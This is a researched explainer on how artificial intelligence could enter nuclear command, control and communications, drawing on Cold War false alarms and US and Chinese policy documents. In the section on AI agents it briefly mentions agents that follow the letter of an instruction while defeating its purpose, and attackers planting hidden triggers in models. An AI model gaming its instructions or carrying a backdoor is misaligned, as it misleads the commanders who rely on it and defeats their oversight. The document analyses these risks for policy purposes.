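# Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence: How Policy Research Assesses the Risks

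## How nuclear command works and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn a government of attack, help its leader decide how to respond, and carry the leader's orders to nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. Several of these states are replacing old equipment while their armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI) for other military work. Researchers in think tanks, universities and government are trying to judge whether the combination makes nuclear war more likely.

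The American system is the usual example because serving and former officials have described so much of it in public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, it consists of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems by some estimates. The Congressional Budget Office expects the military to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising them between 2025 and 2034. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes China's system as much simpler and free of Cold War hardware. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which raises the worry that a single failure could disable them.

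In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, the Department of Defense lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control:

- detection, warning and attack characterisation;
- adaptive nuclear planning;
- decision-making conferencing;
- receiving and executing presidential orders;
- enabling the management and direction of forces.

Many analysts use a slightly different list of five: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force management and force direction. Saltini and colleagues attribute this list to the review, but the review uses the wording above. The two lists largely overlap.

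### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

Part of nuclear command is planning that happens years before any launch. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails, and the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions. Military planners then choose targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. This process produces a set of strike options in a binder, the Black Book, which stays near the president at all times. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs this process, and the one that follows warning of an attack, from official documents and interviews with former officials. Knight-Boyle wrote it for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that scientists from the atomic bomb project founded in 1945.

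If an adversary launches a ballistic missile at the United States, infrared sensors on US satellites detect the large plume of heat from its engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send them to three places: North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs nuclear operations, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Early-warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then make a first report to their commanders on how confident they are that an attack is under way. The president could hear of it minutes after the launch.

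Radar detects a missile later than infrared sensors do. Five ground radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles, and Knight-Boyle estimates that they would first detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched. The delay matters because the assessment relies on comparing two independent sources that work on different physical principles, in this case heat and radio reflection. The military calls this dual phenomenology. A fault that causes a false infrared reading is unlikely to affect radar in the same way. However, the president is not required to wait for the radar data.

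While the sensors gather data, officers convene an emergency conference, bringing in first advisers to check the warning against intelligence, then the most senior officials, then the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably skip the intermediate steps. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference run by the senior officer on duty at the Pentagon command centre.

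The president alone decides how to respond. The president can pick an option from the Black Book, which the military simplified after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense to use quickly, or ask STRATCOM for a new plan. STRATCOM's planners can put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a crisis would not leave time to plan one with hundreds. The president can also wait to see whether the missiles land.

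To order a nuclear launch, the president reads a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code confirms the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon command centre then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the missiles. Sending it can take as little as a minute. Launch crews compare the codes with sealed ones from their own safes. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles would be ready to launch in about fifteen minutes. Missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

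A separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority puts the flight time at about 30 minutes for a long-range missile from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one from a submarine near the US coast. A president who wanted to retaliate before the attack damaged American weapons, or the command system itself, would have to fit every step into that time. Some analysts estimate that this leaves less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. A submarine attack would leave even less time. If sending the order and firing the land-based missiles take three minutes in total, a fifteen-minute flight leaves twelve minutes for detection, assessment, conference and decision combined.

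### Why the minutes might or might not matter

Launching under attack means firing missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. The case for keeping that option comes from counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Missile silos do not move, so an enemy can target them, and the owner either fires the missiles in time or risks losing them.

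The argument that the United States does not need to launch on warning rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea might well survive a strike on US territory, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, defenders of the present arrangement argue that American forces can ride out a first attack and that no rule requires the president to launch on warning. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, and the arms control analyst Tom Collina reply, in a book that Knight-Boyle quotes, that the structure of US policy pushes a president towards launching anyway. Both claims can be true, because the submarines allow a president to wait, but waiting risks losing the missiles in silos.

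The argument rests on the idea of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to join an arms race. A state that doubts its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, has such an incentive. AI could therefore affect stability without being used in nuclear command systems, for instance by helping one side find the other's hidden missiles.

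### Positive and negative control

NC3 must ensure that a proper order always produces a launch (positive control) and that nothing else ever does (negative control). Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson call this the "Always/Never" mission in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a Federation of American Scientists report on an expert workshop.

The two demands conflict, because many measures that make a launch more certain also create another way to launch. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of fifty American land-based missiles, for example. A crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys together, and two votes are enough. If an attack kills three of the crews, or if three crews refuse, the launch still goes ahead, which serves positive control. But a wrongful launch also needs only two crews, so the missiles require unlocking codes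 that arrive with the order. If an enemy destroyed the command posts before the order went out, crews with working missiles could not fire them. The military therefore keeps aircraft that can take over sending orders and can launch the land-based missiles directly, but these aircraft must be guarded too.

Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low because of the locks, the codes and the rule that several people must act together. These safeguards would not stop a president from authorising a launch in response to a false alarm. US warning systems have produced false alarms several times, and a president who believed one could send an authentic order to officers in underground bunkers, who would have almost no information about the reason for it. AI in warning and advice is therefore a serious concern, because it can contribute to a mistaken launch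 by shaping what the president believes, even if it has no connection to a launch key.

### Four technologies under one name

People use "AI" for at least four kinds of software, and they fail in different ways.

The oldest kind of AI follows fixed rules that people wrote in advance. For example, a rule might raise an alert when a heat source has a certain brightness and pattern of movement. An engineer can trace an output back to the rule that produced it, but the system may fail in situations that the people who wrote the rules didn't anticipate. Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop said US early warning already uses this kind of AI to merge data from several command centres.

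A trained classifier learns from examples. Developers show a program thousands of labelled images, with and without an object such as a mobile missile launcher, and a learning procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. It can then sort new images or flag odd sensor readings, using patterns that no one could have written down as rules. Its accuracy tends to fall when conditions no longer resemble those in the examples. An adversary can also fool it by making changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice, or corrupt the examples before training begins.

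Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text to produce new text. In a nuclear setting an LLM might summarise intelligence reports, write training scenarios or recommend a course of action. It can also produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, and even specialists often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

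An agent is typically a language model with access to software tools, so it can search a database, run a program or send a message, and decide for itself what to do next. An agent may act on a mistake before an analyst has a chance to catch it, whereas a classifier only displays its output on a screen. Wolfsthal and Stephenson add two dangers specific to agents. Agents sometimes follow the letter of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose, and an attacker could plant a hidden trigger that makes a well-behaved system cause harm.

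A sentence such as "the military uses AI in early warning" could refer to any of the four, from the first, which has been routine for years, to the fourth, which would be a radical change.

### Eight places for AI along the path

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The participants' ideas, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), fall into eight uses of AI. The table lists them roughly in the order in which a warning moves through nuclear command.

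| Use | What the software might do | Where it meets the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate nuclear explosions and the ageing and safety of warheads | Years earlier, in the laboratory |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict breakdowns | Beforehand, in the upkeep of sensors, networks and missiles |
| Force management | Help with training, logistics and deployments | Beforehand and during a crisis, in the readiness of the forces |
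| Planning | Draft and check war plans and targets | When planners fill the Black Book, or when the president asks for a new option |
| Situation monitoring | Combine and analyse sensor data, including early warning | Satellite detection, radar confirmation and assessment |
| Decision-making | Support the conference and advise the president | The conference and the choice |
| Communications | Route messages and strengthen or change the links | Every link, above all the one that carries the order |
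| Force direction | Anything from sturdier signalling to, at the extreme, automated launch | From the president's choice to the launch |

Participants saw little danger in the laboratory uses but potentially extreme danger in using AI to advise decision-makers. The most detailed ranking came in an essay for the meeting by Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who once worked on strategic stability for the Joint Staff. He ranks force management as the safest use because it resembles civilian logistics. Software that predicts which part will fail, or keeps cryptographic keys up to date, adds little risk and might prevent mistakes like the US Air Force's mishandling of nuclear weapons and components in 2007. Planning ranks close behind. Machine learning already helps American analysts with the first sorting of satellite images, which are used in choosing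 targets.

Experts disagree somewhat about using AI in early warning. Long thinks it would add only a modest risk of false alarm to a process that is already partly automatic, and that it could help by quickly comparing a new signal with records of past launches. Others at the meeting worried that using AI to merge sensor data would make accidental error more likely. Neither side offered error rates, so their disagreement rests on judgement, and it may depend on which of the four technologies each had in mind.

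Long breaks decision support into small steps. The first puts the Black Book on a tablet, with the same words and diagrams. Later steps add three-dimensional displays, then links to databases, then software that predicts what the president is looking for and offers it unasked. In the last step, the software recommends courses of action, with the arguments for and against. No single step looks outrageous, but Long says each probably moves further towards the risky end of the range. Uses in force direction also vary in risk. Long considers it fairly safe for software to find a new route for a launch order after an attack has cut the usual ones. He places software that reassigns targets among the remaining missiles when one fails at launch at the dangerous end, even if it acts only after a presidential authorisation.

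Saltini and colleagues stress that warning, decision support and targeting form a continuous cycle, in which a detected launch informs the assessment of the situation and that assessment changes the priority of targets. A mistake in the warning stage can therefore reach the president as part of an overall assessment, where its origin is hard to see. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so a tool that a commander buys for conventional war could end up in the nuclear chain without anyone deciding to put it there.

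### Why the evidence is indirect

Outsiders cannot inspect most of what this section describes. The president's guidance on using nuclear weapons is secret, and Congress receives an unclassified description of it. Public accounts conflict even on simple points, such as how the first warning would reach the president. Some people with experience of the system say it could come as a call to a mobile phone, while General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that a formal procedure exists. The role of AI is even less clear. In 2025, participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop, some of them from government, knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposed use of AI in NC3, and public reporting did not show whether NC3 already used LLMs.

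Opening the files would not settle the larger question, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. At least two such states have existed since the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, about 77 years ago. If the chance of war had been 1 per cent in each of those years, the probability of getting through all 77 without one would have been 0.99^77, or about 46 per cent. Even at nearly 4 per cent a year, it would have been about one in twenty. The record is therefore compatible with either a very safe system or a rather dangerous one that has been lucky. It cannot show whether a particular piece of software has raised or lowered the risk, especially software that has existed for only a few of those years.

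Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They study near misses instead of wars, and use budgets and testimony when they lack technical specifications. To assess sensors they cannot examine, they reason from physics and engineering. Because they cannot observe a president under attack, they study how volunteers or language models behave in fictional crises.

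## Case histories of false alarms and automated launch systems

False alarms are the closest thing to a test of nuclear warning systems under real conditions. Think tanks that write about AI tend to cite the same few cases and draw the same lesson, that a person prevented a war by doubting a machine that was wrong. Whether the cases support that lesson depends on what failed in each one and what information the person had.

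American warning staff often dealt with false signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, describes three levels of emergency conference: a missile display conference among duty officers, a threat assessment conference that adds senior officers and takes the first steps to protect the forces, and a missile attack conference that includes the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms led to threat assessment conferences, and none led to a missile attack conference.

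One of the four began when a West Coast radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine missile. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), the memo he wrote that day, records that the radar had reported "with high confidence" a missile that would land off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left.

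### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual story that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), based on declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. A rule about tapes would prevent a technician's mistake, but it is hard to be sure that a fault is fixed when no one can reproduce it. NORAD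 moved its software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million.

In a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter how officers had caught the error. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD, so officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

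The following June, a faulty 46-cent chip corrupted a message that NORAD sent all day to check its lines to other command posts. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see this happening because they had no display of what their computers were sending out.

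At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later, more. SAC officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as his instructions required. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after that the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

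The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedure, the conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and it took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was wrong. Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. It found the fault, but the test also sent out the false warning again, and SAC's crews returned to their aircraft.

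The chip produced nonsense that a trained officer could recognise on sight, but the November simulation had been designed to look like a real attack. Brown wrote that NORAD's operators could not immediately tell that it was false. Only a comparison with the sensors exposed the error. AI systems that produce fluent, coherent mistakes would present officers with a problem more like the one in November.

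### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the shift at the bunker near Moscow that received the signal. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had registered as heat from rocket engines.

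In interviews after the story became public in the 1990s, Petrov said he had doubted the alarm because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The radar was weak evidence at first, because missiles from the United States would not have come into its view for some time. Petrov therefore had to make his judgement before an independent check was possible, and a person's doubt mattered more in this case than in the other three alarms. He later admitted that he had not been certain.

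It is less clear that his doubt prevented a war. Petrov could not launch anything himself; he reported to senior commanders, and any decision to retaliate would have come from the Soviet leadership. When Petrov received an award at the United Nations in 2006, Russia's mission there said that neither country would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of one warning system. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also doubts that a satellite alarm alone could have led to a launch. If they are right, a less sceptical officer would have frightened his superiors for a quarter of an hour, until the radars detected no missiles.

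However, Russia's mission had an obvious interest in saying so, and Soviet leaders in 1983 were unusually ready to believe that an attack was coming. National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective from 1981. By September 1983 Andropov led the country, so a warning of American missiles would have gone to him. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret 1990 review by President George H. W. Bush's intelligence advisers, which concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983. No available document shows what Andropov would have done if Petrov had reported an attack.

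### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists set off a Russian alarm when they launched a rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a large, multi-stage rocket rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines patrolled, and its flight resembled that of a Trident missile. A single missile could have been the start of an attack, because a nuclear explosion at high altitude might blind Russia's radars before the main strike. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

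A missile launched from a submarine in those waters could have reached Russia in about ten minutes. The warning went up the chain of command, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracked the rocket until they could tell from its path that it was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

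The radar had worked properly, so a more accurate sensor would have helped much less than a phone call from the office that held Norway's notice of the launch. The incident may have been less dangerous than it seemed. Much of the evidence that the alarm reached Russia's top leadership is Yeltsin's own remark to reporters, which he made during a badly run war in Chechnya, when looking militarily alert was useful to him. Relations with Washington were also good enough that a surprise attack made little sense.

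### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

All four alarms reached people before anything irreversible could happen. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to work after most such people had been killed. Soviet planners feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill the leadership and cut the links to the missile forces, leaving no one able to order retaliation.

The National Security Archive's 2012 account describes Perimeter as semi-automatic. It would act under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, these rockets would broadcast launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command links,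 said the leadership also had to activate the system first, during a crisis.

The officers in the bunker matter most here, but outsiders know least about their role. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who brought Perimeter to public attention in 1993, was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people with so much automation. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. But it is unclear whether the officers were free to refuse once the conditions were met, or were expected to follow a checklist. The system's current status is also unclear. The Archive could say only that Perimeter may have operated into the early 1990s, whereas the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that it was still on duty.

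Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safety measure, arguing that a leader who knows retaliation is certain can wait to see whether an alarm is real. American analysts make the same argument about submarines. But Perimeter also creates the risk of a different kind of false alarm, because it depends on sensors that can recognise a nuclear explosion and on the assumption that silence from Moscow means the leaders are dead. A few American writers have since proposed a similar system for the United States.

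### The Patriot shootdowns

In one case from conventional war, a crew accepted a false classification by software and shot down an allied aircraft. The crew was operating Patriot, an American air defence system whose software classifies the objects on its radar as aircraft or various kinds of missile. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, their battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004) found that the software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

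On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

Analysts often cite these deaths as examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. Researchers have since studied this tendency in experiments. The description is only partly fair in the Tornado case, because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States and its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that headquarters had. The crew also knew that Iraq was firing missiles into Kuwait. A human was in the loop but had only a minute to decide and little information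 to check the software against.

### Did human doubt prevent a war?

Officials at the time credited people with catching the errors. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the electronics had produced false information and the human part of the system had corrected it. After the 1980 alarms, Brown told Carter that another fault might well cause another false alert, but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step.

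The officers of 1979 and 1980 seem lucky in their equipment compared with the Patriot crew. Their command posts had separate lines to some of the sensors, so they could see that satellite and radar data contradicted NORAD's warning, and they doubted it. Without those lines, they would have had little to go on except NORAD's realistic simulation. People were not always the cautious part of the system, either. Under SAC's instructions in June 1980, the duty officer had to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards, SAC changed the instructions so that under most conditions he had to compare NORAD's warning with the sensor data first, and the check no longer depended on one officer's temperament.

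Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who studied the American alarms, puts more weight on circumstances. He argues that officers might have launched bombers or done something worse if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Calm politics explains the mild outcome in 1995 quite well but explains 1983 poorly, given how frightened Soviet leaders were. The American alarms fall in between, since relations were poor but there was no direct confrontation. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and respond with an alert of their own. A US defence official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

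Doubting warnings can also be dangerous, because a warning system has to detect real attacks. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided the June data were false, and asked whether the officers could have handled a genuine attack if stray data had come just before it. Training people to distrust warnings improves negative control but somewhat weakens positive control.

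In these cases, people caught false warnings when they had a second source of information that did not share the first one's fault or, in Petrov's case, a strong idea of what a real attack would look like. Early-warning software that used AI to merge satellite and radar data into a single assessment could hide the kind of mismatch that showed the 1979 attack was a simulation, even if a human still made every decision. Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it. A single tool that assessed the warning and suggested the response would weaken that separation.

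### The limits of the record

Every nuclear alarm in this history ended without a launch, so researchers have no failures for comparison and cannot tell which safeguards were essential and which just happened to be there. Even people who accept the same facts can disagree about how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had been in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. But GAO, Congress's auditing agency, told a committee in 1985 that the false warnings of those years had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

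The facts are often uncertain too. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert in November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews did and that bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown's figure of six minutes is also hard to reconcile with a later National Security Archive summary, which says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The public did not learn of another false alert, in May 1980, for more than thirty years, and its details are still secret. There is even less evidence from the Soviet side, and much of the account of the Petrov incident comes from Petrov himself.

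Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, wrote in his memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates this episode to 9 November 1979, but it may well have happened on 3 June 1980. The November alarm came in the middle of the morning in Washington, whereas the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and 2,200 is the sort of number that a chip replacing zeros with twos would produce.

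None of these alarms involved modern machine learning. Engineers could trace and correct the faults in the chip and the message format, and the corrections would apply to every later message. A trained classifier has no single line of code or component that they could replace in the same way. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that false alarms of the old kind are now much harder to produce, though not impossible, and that AI may bring new ways to fail. Cold War records can help test the first claim, but researchers can test the second only by studying the new systems.

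## What official documents show about AI in nuclear forces

Governments rarely disclose what software their nuclear forces use, but analysts can find evidence in published doctrine and budgets, officers' testimony to legislatures, papers from military universities, and government contracts, which companies often publicize. Analysts compare these documents and trust a claim more when several kinds of source support it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which works from open sources, took this approach in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), surveying official publications alongside technical, media and industry reports.

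Each kind of document supports a different conclusion. Doctrine describes how commanders are supposed to act, and a budget request shows what the military wants to buy. A contract is better evidence because a named buyer has agreed to pay for something, though the supplier may never deliver it. In testimony, a named official gives an account that is usually careful and often meant to win funding. A journal article shows that someone is researching a subject, but the research may have no military customer.

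### Tracing one claim to its source

In her summary, Saalman writes that China "has integrated" AI into decision making and situational awareness in its radars, "early warning platforms" and two types of bomber. Most readers would take this to mean that AI helps China detect incoming missiles.

The phrase seems to come from a contract described in her main text. In November 2020 the Strategic Support Force, then the Chinese military's branch for space and cyber operations, reportedly hired EverSec, a cybersecurity firm that supports China's national computer emergency team, to supply an AI-based "cyber threat sensing and early warning platform". The platform presumably warns of hackers. Saalman found the contract in *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study of Chinese military purchasing by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy. Her summary also drops the word "may" from the main text's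 statement that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion".

The contract supports only the claim that in 2020 the Chinese military ordered AI software to detect cyberattacks. The software might protect nuclear networks or administrative systems such as payroll. Anyone using this literature needs to trace a claim back to the earliest document and check whether later sources changed the verb.

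### What US Strategic Command has told Congress

The United States publishes far more than any other nuclear-armed state. The most quoted statement on AI comes from General Anthony Cotton, who ran STRATCOM until 2025. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, he said that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also repeated the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's commitment to keep a human in the loop. The Trump administration published no new review in 2025, so it has neither renewed nor withdrawn that commitment.

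Cotton gave a better indication of the state of the technology in a less quoted part of his testimony, where he said that he wanted data scientists with AI expertise and that new engineering tools could help to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". His statement is good evidence of an intent to adopt AI. It is also fairly good evidence that most of the work was still ahead in early 2025, since he described a gap that had yet to be bridged.

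His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, answered written questions before his confirmation hearing in October 2025. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, eleven questions deal specifically with NC3. His answers to them never mention AI, but none of those questions was about AI. Elsewhere he wrote that drawing on a wider range of sensors could make missile warnings more accurate. Software that combines so many sources might well use machine learning, but Correll did not say so. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that in a later speech as commander, he listed AI among the developments reshaping the threats that STRATCOM faces.

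Correll's answers also help explain why no one can simply look up the NC3 budget for AI. STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center sets requirements and engineering standards, but the armed services and support agencies buy and run the equipment. By his figure, Air Force Global Strike Command alone is responsible for 68 per cent of nuclear command and control systems. The modernisation money is therefore spread across several budgets, and any of them could include an AI component under a name like "sensor processing".

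The documents are more specific about work further from the launch decision. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains American warheads, released an AI strategy in March 2024 that covers warhead design, manufacturing and monitoring of the stockpile. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, and that it would help install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. For the B-52 bomber, Saalman cites drones that photograph the aircraft's surface for maintenance crews and a 2023 Air Force plan for sensor pods with AI. She guesses that the B-2 bomber probably uses similar tools, since it has similar needs. She found no explicit mention of AI in the Trident submarine missile, and the Minuteman III's guidance system does not learn or adapt.

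### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation as head of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes orders to share data aggressively, expand computing power and become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, lists them as Swarm Forge, Agent Network, Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal, Project Grant, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* says the projects include drone swarms, AI agents for managing battles, turning intelligence into weapons faster, and generative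 AI for its staff.

None of the seven names refers to nuclear forces. However, the Department of War's 2026 memo is addressed to the commanders of the combatant commands, including STRATCOM. Unless Hegseth exempted STRATCOM's staff, they come under the same orders as everyone else. The orders emphasise speed. Courtney, a naval officer who studies procurement, points in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* to a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement", meaning military users should have new commercial models within about a month of release. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the department also plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

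Language models could therefore reach officers who work on nuclear plans without anyone starting a nuclear AI programme. An analyst might use one to summarise the intelligence behind a target list because it was already on the computer. This is an inference from the memo's addressees and the plans for the networks. It would take evidence from STRATCOM to show that anyone there uses a language model for nuclear work.

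### Is nuclear AI a priority?

Paul Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat". Scharre is a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons. The two said that some work continues, for example on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but that the Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. It had recently used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. Their judgement is consistent with Cotton's remarks about a gap and with the names of the seven projects.

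The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that a focus on launch decisions misses how AI is entering nuclear forces, which is through "left of launch" operations. These aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground, by sabotage, cyberattack or bombing. The article traces the term to a 2014 memo in which the Army and Navy chiefs sought a cheaper approach to missile defence. A later Trump administration review grouped pre-launch attacks with interceptors and the hardening of likely targets. Such attacks depend on finding launchers and predicting what their crews will do, tasks well suited to AI.

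The magazine's main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making". General Stanley McChrystal, who once commanded American forces in Afghanistan, advises the company. One of its products reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were correct. This rate is of little help in assessing nuclear use, because it covers predictions of every kind and does not separate out false forecasts of missile launches. Rhombus officials say their software once calmed tension between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. The magazine offers no independent confirmation of this.

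The documents show that American doctrine includes attacks on missiles before launch and that the Air Force pays Rhombus for software that supports strategic decisions. A trade magazine reported in 2024 that Rhombus tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government client. The New Republic infers from these facts that the software might be used before a launch. It does not cite a contract for using the software to choose nuclear targets.

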